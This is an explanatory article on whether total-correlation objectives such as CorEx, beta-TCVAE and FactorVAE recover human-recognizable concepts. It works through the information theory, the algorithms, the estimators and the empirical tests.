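# Do total-correlation objectives in representation learning recover human-recognizable concepts?

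## What is total correlation, and what would count as recovering a human concept?

Total correlation measures how far a set of variables is from independent. It is zero when knowing some of the variables doesn't help predict the others, and it grows as the variables share more information. Satosi Watanabe introduced the quantity in 1960 and connected this kind of analysis with concepts a year later, in *A Note on the Formation of Concept and of Association* (1961).

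Total correlation is now used in representation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program turns raw data, such as pixels or words, into a smaller set of variables that describe the data. These learned hidden variables are called factors. In unsupervised learning, the program has to find them from regularities in the data, without labels. Correlation explanation (CorEx) is a family of methods that looks for factors that account for the dependence among the observed variables. Two neural networks, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, learn factors by making them independent of one another. Both approaches produce columns of numbers, and whether a column corresponds to something a person would recognize, such as the size of an object or a personality trait, is an empirical question.

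*Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg, 2017) traces the approach to Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that brains learn without supervision from redundancy in sensory input. The broader natural abstraction hypothesis is that different learners in the same world, including people and machines, arrive at much the same abstractions. Methods that use total correlation appear to test this hypothesis because they receive no human labels, so a match between their factors and people's concepts would seem to come from the structure of the data.

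### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = the average of −log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Claude Shannon defined entropy in 1948 and showed that it sets the limit on lossless compression. The joint entropy H(X₁, X₂) is the entropy of two variables treated as one, and the conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

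Mutual information is the amount by which the separate entropies of two variables exceed their joint entropy:

I(X₁; X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁, X₂).

Mutual information is zero for independent variables. If X₂ is a copy of X₁, the pair has no more entropy than X₁ alone, so the mutual information equals the entropy of X₁. Unlike the correlation coefficient, which measures only linear relationships, mutual information measures dependence of any form.

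The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same values:

D(p ‖ q) = the average, under p, of log [p(x) / q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. It can be read as the average number of extra bits per item needed to compress data from p with a code designed for q instead of one designed for p. D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

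### Total correlation and the coin

Total correlation extends mutual information to any number of variables. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, give it in two equivalent forms:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = D( p(x₁, …, xₙ) ‖ p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ) ).

The product in the second form is the distribution the variables would have if each kept its own frequencies but were independent of the rest. The two forms agree because the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum. The average of log p(x₁, …, xₙ) is minus the joint entropy, and the average of each −log p(xᵢ) is the entropy of xᵢ. Total correlation is zero exactly when the variables are independent, which follows from the second form.

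Suppose someone flips a fair coin and three people write down the result correctly. Each record has an entropy of 1 bit, so the separate entropies add up to 3 bits. The three records can only be heads-heads-heads or tails-tails-tails, so the joint entropy is 1 bit, and the total correlation is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The other form gives the same number, because each of the two possible outcomes has probability 1/2, independent records would give it probability 1/8, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, 4, is 2.

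Now condition on the coin. Conditional total correlation replaces every entropy with the entropy that remains once some variable Y is known:

TC(X|Y) = H(X₁|Y) + … + H(Xₙ|Y) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ|Y).

If Y is the coin flip, knowing Y leaves no uncertainty about the records, so every term is zero and the total correlation falls from 2 bits to 0. The conditional total correlation is still zero if the three people make occasional mistakes independently of one another, even though knowing the coin flip then leaves some uncertainty about each record. A factor that makes the observed variables independent in this way is a mediator, and a common cause is the standard example.

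Total correlation increases when the same bit of information is copied across more variables. The worked examples in *Total Correlation*, a documentation page for the Python library dit, give n − 1 bits for n copies of one fair bit. An object's position, which affects many pixels at once, can therefore contribute far more than a detail confined to a few pixels.

Another example from dit shows, by contrast, that variables can be dependent without a compact concept behind the dependence. Take two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so a table of pairwise correlations would show no dependence, but any two determine the third, and the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The three variables become independent only when all of them are fixed, so a factor that removes the dependence has to store the entire outcome, which takes 2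 bits to account for 1 bit of total correlation.

The name "total correlation" can mislead, and *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced β-TCVAE, calls it "unfortunate" because the quantity measures dependence in general.

### Two opposite uses

Let X stand for the observed variables, such as pixels or survey answers, and Y for the learned factors. CorEx looks for factors that make TC(X|Y) small, so that little dependence remains among the observed variables once the factors are known. The autoencoder methods instead reduce TC(Y), the dependence among the factors themselves, as does independent component analysis (ICA), an older technique for separating mixed signals. With the three records of the coin, CorEx succeeds if it finds the coin. A penalty on TC(Y) doesn't affect whether a method finds the coin, but it does penalize a code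 that stores the coin twice, since two copies have a total correlation of 1 bit.

Each aim has a useless solution if pursued alone. A factor that stores the whole data point leaves no uncertainty about any observed variable, so TC(X|Y) is zero even though the factor has simplified nothing. TC(Y) is also zero when the factors are independent random noise, which carries no information about the data. To rule out these solutions, the 2014 version of CorEx limits how many values a factor can take, and the autoencoders have to rebuild the data from the factors.

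The choice between the two aims matters most when human concepts are correlated. Ver Steeg and Galstyan give the example of extraversion and agreeableness, two personality traits that tend to occur together. Strictly independent factors cannot match both traits, however good the data. The 2014 version of CorEx does not assume that factors are independent. However, the one-layer objective that Ver Steeg presents in 2017 combines both aims by minimizing TC(X|Y) + TC(Y).

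### What a variational autoencoder optimizes

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an input x into a short code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, both steps involve probability. For each dimension j of the code the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The program draws a random number εⱼ from a standard normal distribution and sets zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ. The decoder then takes z and produces a probability distribution over possible inputs. Training adjusts the two networks together to maximize, on average over the data,

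L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − D( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Here q(z|x) is the distribution the encoder produces for x, p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution, and E is the average over codes from the encoder. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal, whose dimensions are independent.

The term E[log p(x|z)] rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder's noise is Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the term equals a constant minus the average squared error divided by 2τ², as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. The other term, a penalty, keeps each code close to the prior. For a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior, it equals half the sum over dimensions of μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ², which is zero when μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1 for every input. A dimension that carries information about the input must depart from those values, which raises the penalty. Without the penalty,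 the same textbook notes, the encoder could place every input at its own narrow, distant point. Reconstruction would be excellent, but nearby codes would have no particular relation to one another.

The objective also has a justification in probability theory, which Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive from the identity

log p(x) = L(x) + D( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ).

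The left side is the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. The divergence on the right measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from the true distribution of codes given x, which would take too much computation to calculate. Since a divergence is never negative, L(x) cannot exceed log p(x), so it is called the evidence lower bound. Raising it improves the model of the data, the encoder's approximation, or both.

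This objective has no term for human concepts and no explicit term for total correlation. The usual encoder draws the dimensions of the code independently for any single image, but they can still be dependent in the aggregated posterior, the distribution of codes over the whole data set. Suppose half the images have codes very close to (−1, −1) and the other half very close to (1, 1). The two dimensions are independent within each image, but across the data set either can be predicted from the other, and their total correlation is close to 1 bit. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE add a penalty on the total correlation of the aggregated posterior.

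### Three ways to test a match

A human-recognizable concept is a property or category that people can name, agree on and use. Researchers have tested learned factors against such concepts by comparing the factors with the known causes of artificial data and with categories that experts already use, and by seeing what people can do with the factors.

Artificial data allow the most exact comparison. The dSprites data set consists of small black-and-white images of a single shape, generated by varying five factors: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The true values of these generating factors are recorded for every image. A code is disentangled if each of its dimensions responds to only one generating factor. Chen and colleagues measure this with the mutual information gap. For each factor, they find the two dimensions of the code that have the most mutual information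 with it, subtract the second-highest value from the highest, and divide by the factor's entropy. The score is the average of the results over all factors. If the top two dimensions are equally informative about horizontal position, that factor contributes zero, even when the two together determine the position exactly.

Real data seldom come with a record of their causes, but specialists often have categories for them. Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran CorEx on about ten thousand people's answers to a fifty-statement personality survey and compared the resulting groups of statements with the five traits the survey was designed to measure. They also compared factors from DNA data with sex, geography and ethnicity. Agreement with such categories is evidence about real data, but the survey is a favorable case because its designers wrote each statement to gauge one trait, which built the categories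 into the data.

The remaining test is whether people can use the factors. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave participants a control for each dimension of a code and asked them to adjust an image until it matched a target. In some sessions participants could also label the dimensions. Being able to use a factor was somewhat different from being able to name it. One student, working with a β-TCVAE trained on handwritten digits, had a physical sense of some dimensions but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

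A model can score perfectly against the generating factors and still be hard for people to use. Ross and colleagues included a model of dSprites whose controls were the generating factors, so its disentanglement scores were perfect by construction. Fifteen online participants completed 75% of its reconstructions on average and gave up on the rest, compared with 15% completed for an ordinary autoencoder. In a separate quiz, participants judged from example images whether one dimension was low, medium or high, and they did little better than guessing on rotation. This was partly due to the quiz's design, because a rotation near zero looks almost the same as one near a full turn.

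The definition of disentanglement also helps explain the gap. It requires a dimension to depend on only one generating factor, but it doesn't restrict how. A dimension could encode size in scrambled order, so that steadily increasing its value made the object small, then large, then medium. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) therefore proposes a stricter property, alignment, which also requires a dimension to rise or fall consistently, on average, with the factor it encodes.

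The factors that generate the data may be unfamiliar to people. Marconato and colleagues mention the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, which few people understand. They do not count "redness", which everyone with ordinary color vision can use, as a cause of the apple's appearance. A method can also learn recognizable concepts that are not the generating factors, even from a toy data set. If the data set's makers drew rectangles by varying width and height, a method might learn one factor for area and another for elongation. People would easily name both, but the disentanglement score would be poor because each depends on width and height together.

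A factor that perfectly matches an expert's category could still mean nothing to most users. The category "intraepithelial", for example, may be essential to a doctor and meaningless to a patient. A factor can also match its label but contain more information than the label covers, a problem that researchers call concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe networks that learn shape and size on dSprites from full labels for both. A classifier given only those two learned concepts can predict better than chance whether the object is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner, although neither should contain information about position.

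## How does correlation explanation find factors?

CorEx scores a factor by how much total correlation it removes. If X stands for the observed variables and Y for the factor, Ver Steeg and Galstyan define the amount removed as

TC(X; Y) = TC(X) − TC(X|Y)

and say that Y "explains" this much of the correlation in X.

### The objective

Substituting the definitions of the two total correlations and pairing up the entropies gives

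TC(X; Y) = [H(X₁) − H(X₁|Y)] + … + [H(Xₙ) − H(Xₙ|Y)] − [H(X) − H(X|Y)].

Each bracket is a mutual information, so

TC(X; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + … + I(Xₙ; Y) − I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) treats all the observed variables together as one.

If Y is the coin flip in the earlier example of three correct records, each record has 1 bit of mutual information with Y, and so do the three records together. Y therefore explains 3 − 1 = 2 bits, which is all of the total correlation. If we add a fourth record, of an unrelated coin, and Y copies that record instead, the sum and the subtracted term are both 1 bit, so Y explains nothing. Information found in only one variable cancels out, while a bit copied across several variables counts once for each copy beyond the first. InfoMax, an older principle for unsupervised learning, maximizes I(X; Y), the same quantity that CorEx subtracts. Ver Steeg points out that a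 program can maximize it simply by memorizing the data.

Correlation explanation searches over rules p(y|x), which give the probability of each value of Y for every possible row of data. Y can take only k values, where the user chooses k. The search still looks impractical, because fifty yes-or-no questions allow about 10¹⁵ different sets of answers, and each needs its own probabilities.

Most data also have more than one source of dependence. A single factor with enough values could encode every combination of several causes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of causes. Ver Steeg and Galstyan instead use m factors and give each one its own group of variables. If Gⱼ is the group that belongs to factor Yⱼ, CorEx maximizes

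TC(G₁; Y₁) + … + TC(Gₘ; Yₘ)

over the groups and the factors together. No variable may belong to two groups. With that restriction the sum can never exceed TC(X), so researchers can compare models of different sizes by how much of the total each one accounts for.

To search over groups, the program uses a weight αᵢⱼ, which is 1 if variable Xᵢ belongs to group j and 0 if it does not. The objective becomes

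the sum over factors j of [ the sum over variables i of αᵢⱼ I(Xᵢ; Yⱼ) − I(X; Yⱼ) ].

### The algorithm

The input is a table with N rows, such as people or documents, and n columns, the observed variables. The user sets the number of factors, m, and the number of values each factor can take, k. In the paper that introduced CorEx, Ver Steeg and Galstyan used factors with two values in every experiment.

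1. **Random start.** For every row, the program assigns random probabilities to the values of each factor. These probabilities are the row's labels. It also draws every weight αᵢⱼ at random between 1/2 and 1, so that at first every variable belongs partly to every group.
2. **Marginals.** The program averages the labels over all rows to estimate p(yⱼ), and over the rows in which Xᵢ has the value xᵢ to estimate p(yⱼ|xᵢ). From these it calculates I(Xᵢ; Yⱼ).
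3. **Soft assignment.** Each weight moves part of the way toward exp(γ[I(Xᵢ; Yⱼ) − M]), where M is the most information that Xᵢ has about any factor. The target is 1 for the variable's best factor and lower for the others. As the factors account for more correlation, γ rises and the lower targets approach 0.
4. **New labels.** For each row x, the program recalculates p(yⱼ|x) as p(yⱼ)/Zⱼ(x) times the product, over all variables i, of [p(yⱼ|xᵢ)/p(yⱼ)] raised to the power αᵢⱼ. The number Zⱼ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
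5. **Repetition.** The program returns to the second step until the objective stops changing noticeably or it has completed 1,000 rounds.

The formula in the fourth step comes from setting the derivative of the objective to zero while holding the weights fixed. It defines the labels only implicitly, because they depend on the marginals, which are averages of the labels. A self-consistent solution is a set of labels that the formula returns unchanged.

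Suppose a factor for the coin is heads half the time, its current labels agree with each record 90% of the time, and all the weights are 1. For a row that reads heads-heads-tails, each "heads" multiplies the odds of heads by 9 and the "tails" divides them by 9. The final odds are 9 to 1, so the new label is heads with probability 90%. A variable independent of the factor has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

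In a companion paper, *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) prove that repeating these updates with fixed weights between 0 and 1 never lowers the objective and always settles at a fixed point. They have no such guarantee for updates to the weights. Even when the procedure settles, the solution may be only a local optimum, meaning that small changes cannot improve it but a very different solution might be better. In *Anchored Correlation Explanation*, Gallagher, Reing and colleagues (2016) suggest running the program from several random starts and keeping the run that explains the most total correlation.

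The normalizing number Zⱼ(x) can also be used to rank the factors. At a fixed point, the average of log Zⱼ(x) over the rows equals factor j's contribution to the objective, so the ranking needs no extra computation.

### Why the cost is linear and spare factors go unused

The program stores labels only for the N rows in the table and never considers other possible rows. It builds each label from n separate ratios, each involving one observed variable and one factor. One round therefore takes a number of operations proportional to m × n × N, so doubling the number of variables doubles the work. Ver Steeg and Galstyan's unoptimized program took about 12 minutes to process 20,000 variables on a 2012 laptop. The number of rows needed to estimate each ratio accurately does not depend on how many other variables there are.

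Users must choose the number of factors, m, without knowing the right number, but choosing too many does little harm. Suppose six people correctly record one coin flip, which gives a total correlation of 5 bits. One factor for all six records explains all 5 bits. Two factors with three records each explain 2 + 2 = 4 bits, and six factors with one record each explain nothing, since a single variable has no total correlation. Splitting a group that has one common cause lowers the score, so the best solution leaves the spare factors without variables.

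Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested CorEx on artificial data with five clusters of related variables and some unrelated noise variables, allowing it ten factors. The groups had roughly formed within ten rounds and were exact by the fiftieth. The noise variables and the factors that explained nothing were easy to identify and discard. However, CorEx may not always settle on the right number of factors, because a local optimum may split a group.

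### Stacking layers

To build a second layer, the program replaces each row of data with the most likely value of each factor for that row and runs the same algorithm on the new table. Suppose the first layer wrongly split the example's six records into two groups. Its two factors are then copies of each other, with a total correlation of 1 bit. A factor in the second layer can explain that bit, which brings the total explained back to 5 bits.

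The companion paper proves that the contributions of successive layers add up to a lower bound on TC(X). When a new layer contributes almost nothing, the factors below it are nearly independent and the program can stop. Human concepts that tend to occur together, such as extraversion and agreeableness, can remain separate factors in the first layer while the second layer accounts for the correlation between them.

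### The synthetic tree

Ver Steeg and Galstyan first tested CorEx on artificial data with a known tree structure. The top of the tree is a hidden yes-or-no variable. Eight more hidden variables sit below it, and each copies its value but flips it with probability 1/3. Each of the eight has c observed variables, called leaves. A leaf shows its parent's value with probability 2/c and otherwise shows a third symbol meaning "erased". An average of two leaves per branch therefore reveal the parent's value in each row, whatever the value of c, and a single leaf provides little information about its parent. The researchers generated at least 200 rows, and two rows per leaf for the larger trees.

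The task was to sort the leaves by parent. Each method's score was its adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and averages 0 for a random one. The methods compared with CorEx included ICA, principal component analysis, k-means, hierarchical and spectral clustering, non-negative matrix factorization and restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network. All the methods did fairly well with small and medium numbers of leaves, but only CorEx continued to recover the groups as the number grew. ICA and hierarchical clustering were the next best. CorEx also recovered the values of the eight hidden variables perfectly.

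The data suited CorEx, because every leaf had exactly one parent and the method places every variable in exactly one group. Several of the competing programs ran on default settings. The comparison also left out algorithms designed to reconstruct trees, whose computation grows with at least the square of the number of variables. *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2017) later included one such algorithm in a similar test of a newer version of CorEx on continuous data. The tree algorithm clearly performed best with few variables but did poorly with many.

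### A dependence that CorEx barely detects

CorEx is much less suited to dependence that appears only when three or more variables are considered together. The standard case is XOR ("exclusive or"), as in the earlier example of two fair coins and a third variable, X₃ = X₁ XOR X₂, that records whether they differ. Their total correlation is 1 bit. The formula for TC(X; Y) gives the following values for three possible factors.

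| Factor Y | I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) + I(X₃; Y) | I(X; Y) | Total correlation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of X₁ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Whether all three variables are 0 | 0.93 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.12 bits |
| The entire outcome (four values) | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

A copy of X₁ explains nothing because X₁ alone gives no information about either of the other two variables. The factor that marks the all-zero outcome does slightly better. It is 1 in a quarter of the rows, so its entropy is 0.81 bits, and it has 0.31 bits of mutual information with each of the three variables, so it explains 3 × 0.31 − 0.81, or about 0.12 bits. If the factor is probabilistic and marks only about 85% of the all-zero rows, the amount explained rises to about 0.17 bits. Marking any of the other three outcomes would work equally well, so the random start would determine which one the factor marks.

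The four-valued factor explains all the correlation, but only by memorizing the data. A person would describe these data with a rule: the third variable indicates whether the first two differ. A factor cannot express this rule, because a factor's value changes from row to row, while the rule holds in every row. CorEx favors information that many variables repeat, so it can find a human concept only if many variables repeat information about that concept.

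### What later versions change

In their 2014 companion paper, Ver Steeg and Galstyan allow a variable to belong to more than one group. They set αᵢⱼ to an estimate of how much of Yⱼ's information about Xᵢ is missing from the other factors. On monthly stock returns for 388 large American companies, this version connected the retailer Target both to a group of department stores and to a group that included home improvement chains. The estimate is a rule of thumb, and they did not establish how accurate it is.

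**The information sieve** (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2015) finds one factor at a time. It finds the factor Y that explains the most total correlation, then replaces each variable with a remainder. The remainder must be independent of Y and, together with Y, determine the variable's original value. For instance, if several records of a coin flip contain occasional mistakes, each record's remainder can indicate whether that record disagrees with Y. The remainders and Y then become the data for the next round. If the remainders meet both conditions exactly, the total correlation of the original data equals the part that Y explains plus the total correlation of the new data. The method stops when another factor would explain nothing, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of factors in advance.

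A remainder may need more possible values than the variable it replaces, which makes later estimates less reliable. On 50,000 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, the sieve stopped at 12 factors, which accounted for about 40 bits. Ver Steeg and Galstyan thought that more factors would probably have helped if the remainders had not grown. Ver Steeg later called this version impractical for most real problems. *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables* (2016) develops a linear sieve for continuous data. This sieve is fast but becomes numerically unstable after many repetitions.

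**Linear CorEx** finds all its factors together. Each factor is a weighted sum of the observed variables plus Gaussian noise. Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues (2019), in *Fast structure learning with modular regularization*, choose the weights to minimize

TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) + Q₁ + … + Qₙ.

The first two terms are the combined objective that Ver Steeg presented in 2017. The penalties Qᵢ favor modular models, in which each observed variable depends on only one factor. For Gaussian variables, Ver Steeg and colleagues prove that a model is modular exactly when TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) = 0 and TC(Y|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

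The penalties also save computation. The first term depends on the error in predicting Xᵢ from all the factors, and calculating it requires a slow matrix inversion. If the model is modular, a simpler prediction is correct. Qᵢ is half the logarithm of the ratio of the simpler prediction's squared error to the exact prediction's, so adding Qᵢ cancels the exact error and leaves the simpler one. The program then needs only pairwise statistics, and the computation per step again grows linearly with the number of variables. Because it uses only pairwise statistics, linear CorEx cannot detect the XOR relation.

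Ver Steeg and colleagues tested linear CorEx on 300 samples from a model with 64 hidden factors and a lot of noise. As they added observed variables, it was the only method that came close to recovering the groups perfectly. The extra variables helped because each carried a little more information about the same 64 factors. Its results still improved with more variables when the factors were correlated or some variables had extra parents. *Efficient Covariance Estimation from Temporal Data* (2019) stresses that the penalties encourage modular structure without imposing it, so a variable can keep weaker ties to other factors.

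One set of factors for a whole data set can blur relationships that hold in only part of it. In *Learning Local Higher-Order Interactions with Total Correlation* (2024), Kerby, White and Moon therefore divide the data into clusters and run linear CorEx inside each one. They tested this on artificial data with two well-separated clusters, which had 1,000 samples each and no relationships in common. The local version scored 0.90 out of 1 at identifying the related variables, while ordinary linear CorEx scored 0.60. At that sample size, the advantage disappeared when the clusters had the same average and the program could not separate them.

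**Anchoring** lets a person steer the factors. Gallagher and colleagues apply CorEx to text, where each variable records whether a word occurs in a document and each factor is a topic. To anchor a word to a topic, the user fixes its weight αᵢⱼ at a chosen strength β of at least 1, and the program updates the other weights as usual. This resembles the information bottleneck, a method that compresses data while preserving information about a label. Here, the anchored word acts as the label. For example, a user could anchor the name of a rare disease to find a topic about it in clinical notes. If the topic then matches the user's idea of the disease, however, the match is partly due to the user's choice of anchor.

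More recently, *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* (Xie, Khot and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to bring in human concepts. The model reads each document and writes short descriptions of properties relevant to a stated goal, such as the kinds of film a customer likes. A second model estimates how well each property fits each document, and linear CorEx groups the properties that tend to occur together. On 211 test dialogues about films, a recommender that used these factors had the right film among its top five suggestions 13.9% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the language model, compared with 3.4% for the best competing topic method and 9.1% for a majority baseline. The factors are easy to read because each comes with descriptions in plain English, but those descriptions come from a model trained on human writing, and CorEx only groups them.

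Conditional total correlation is also used to check other methods. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) trains VAEs on simulated physical systems with many interacting parts, then calculates the total correlation that remains after conditioning on the code. Any value above zero indicates dependence that the code does not capture.

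## How do β-TCVAE and FactorVAE make factors independent?

β-TCVAE and FactorVAE both build on β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. β-VAE multiplies the penalty in the variational autoencoder's objective by a number β, usually greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β D( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Larger values often produce codes whose dimensions match the generating factors more closely, but the reconstructions become blurrier. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE are designed to get the same benefit with less blur by increasing the weight on only the part of the penalty that measures total correlation.

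### Why a heavier penalty can separate factors

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that the average penalty is an upper limit on how much information the code can carry about an input. With a large β, the code keeps only information that greatly improves the reconstruction. They trained two models on pictures of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the position over four dimensions of the code, and the dot sometimes jumped when one dimension changed slightly. The β-VAE, with β = 150, used two dimensions, and the dot moved smoothly.

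In another test, Burgess and colleagues gave a model the true generating factors of dSprites and gradually raised the total information that could reach the decoder. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), only position got through. Size also got through by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position came first because an object drawn a few pixels out of place matches the original badly. The order reflects how much each factor affects the pixels, which may not match how much it matters to people.

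Burgess and colleagues suggest that factors end up in separate dimensions because they need different levels of precision. The encoder sets the noise separately for each dimension, so it can give two factors different precision only by placing them in different dimensions. This hypothesis doesn't explain why a code would separate horizontal from vertical position. The two received equal amounts of information in the dSprites test, so a pair of diagonal directions would work just as well.

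### Splitting the penalty into three parts

Chen and colleagues show that total correlation is already part of the ordinary VAE penalty. The penalty is the average of log [q(z|x) / p(z)]. Let q(z) be the aggregated posterior and q(z₁), …, q(z_d) the distributions of its separate dimensions. The ratio inside the logarithm is then a product of three ratios:

q(z|x) / p(z) = [ q(z|x) / q(z) ] × [ q(z) / (q(z₁) × … × q(z_d)) ] × [ (q(z₁) × … × q(z_d)) / p(z) ].

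Taking logarithms and averaging over all images and their codes gives

average of D( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + TC(z) + the sum over j of D( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much information the code carries about which image it came from. TC(z) is the total correlation of the aggregated posterior. The remaining sum, the dimension-wise KL, measures how far each dimension's overall distribution is from the prior. It has one term per dimension because the prior's dimensions are independent.

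In the earlier example, codes are centered on (−1, −1) for half the images and (1, 1) for the other half. If the codes have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension, both dimensions record which half an image belongs to. An alternative code records this only in the first dimension and fills the second with noise from the prior.

| Code | I(x; z) | TC(z) | Dimension-wise KL | Whole penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
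| Stored in both dimensions | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4.66 bits | 6.66 bits |
| Stored in one dimension | 1 bit | 0 | 2.33 bits | 3.33 bits |

Removing the duplicate brings the total correlation to zero, and the decoder can still distinguish the two halves. β-VAE multiplies the whole penalty by β, including the 1 bit of mutual information that the decoder needs. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) attributes β-VAE's worse reconstructions to this. If β is too high, the code holds too little information to recover the true factors.

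β-TCVAE therefore applies β only to the total correlation:

E[log p(x|z)] − I(x; z) − β TC(z) − the dimension-wise KL.

FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih developed independently, subtracts γ TC(z) from the ordinary VAE objective. That objective already subtracts TC(z) once, so FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have the same objective when γ = β − 1. Both still need the reconstruction term because, as Kim and Mnih note, low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement.

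Experiments partly support the expectation that these methods lose less information than β-VAE. On 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated scenes, the best FactorVAE and β-VAE settings had similar disentanglement scores, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was lower (3,515 versus 3,570). On pictures of chairs, Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE learned the chair's material and the rotation of swivel legs, two subtle properties that β-VAE missed. They thought learning these properties probably required more mutual information than β-VAE allows.

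The extra penalty can still make a model fit the data less well. On dSprites, Kim and Mnih estimated the log-probability that each model assigned to the data, where higher is better. It was −43.3 for an ordinary VAE, −46.1 for the β-VAE with the best disentanglement score and −51.9 for the best FactorVAE. On 3D Shapes, FactorVAE did better than β-VAE by this measure. Chen and colleagues also removed the penalty on mutual information, but this made no significant difference to the results.

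### How β-TCVAE estimates total correlation

Calculating TC(z) requires the density q(z), which is the average of the encoder's densities for all N images. For dSprites, calculating q(z) exactly at a single point would take 737,280 evaluations, one per image, which is too many to repeat throughout training.

Averaging over a random batch of images instead of the whole dataset can greatly underestimate a code's density. Suppose there are 1,000 images whose codes do not overlap. The true density of a code is then 1/1,000 of its density under the image it came from. A separate random batch of ten images will miss that image about 99% of the time, and the estimate will be close to zero. Kim and Mnih tried batch averaging on dSprites with ten-dimensional codes. Even with 10,000 images in the batch, it gave negative values for total correlation, which cannot be negative.

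Chen and colleagues use minibatch-weighted sampling instead:

1. Draw M images at random and draw one code from the encoder's distribution for each.
2. Calculate the density of every code under the encoder's distribution for every image in the batch, which gives an M × M table.
3. For each code, add up its M densities and divide by N × M. The result is the estimate of q(z).
4. Do the same for each dimension separately to estimate q(z₁), …, q(z_d).
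5. For each code, subtract the sum of the logarithms of the single-dimension estimates from the logarithm of the estimate of q(z). The average over the batch is the estimate of TC(z).

The batch now always includes the image that a code came from, but the estimate is biased. In the example with 1,000 images and batches of ten, it gives 1/10,000 of the density under that image, which is ten times too low. The estimates for single dimensions are also too low on average. Total correlation depends on the difference between the estimate for the whole code and those for single dimensions, so the result can be too high or too low.

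Much of this bias doesn't affect training. *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019) shows that the method's estimate of the entropy of q(z) equals an estimate for the batch alone plus log N. Since log N is constant, training responds only to the total correlation within the batch. Kim and Mnih had tried essentially the same correction and found a trade-off similar to β-VAE's. Chen and colleagues, however, obtained better results and found that small batches still worked well on a set of synthetic faces.

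A variant, minibatch stratified sampling, gives the code's own image its correct weight of 1/N. Its estimate of q(z) is right on average, but its logarithm is still too low on average. The two versions performed similarly in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested minibatch-weighted and stratified sampling on artificial Gaussian codes whose total correlation could be calculated. Minibatch-weighted sampling generally underestimated the total correlation. Stratified sampling was fairly accurate with fewer than four dimensions, but in higher dimensions it overestimated the total correlation when the true value was small, as training is meant to make it. Both estimators can also cause training to switch off dimensions of the code unintentionally.

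### How FactorVAE estimates total correlation

FactorVAE avoids calculating q(z). It trains a discriminator, a second neural network that distinguishes real codes from shuffled ones:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw a code for each. These are the real codes.
2. Encode another batch and shuffle the values of each dimension separately across the batch. A shuffled code might combine the first value from one image with the second value from another.
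3. Train the discriminator to output D(z), the probability that a code z is real.
4. Average log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over the real codes. This is the estimate of TC(z).
5. Update the autoencoder to lower this estimate along with its usual losses, then update the discriminator and repeat.

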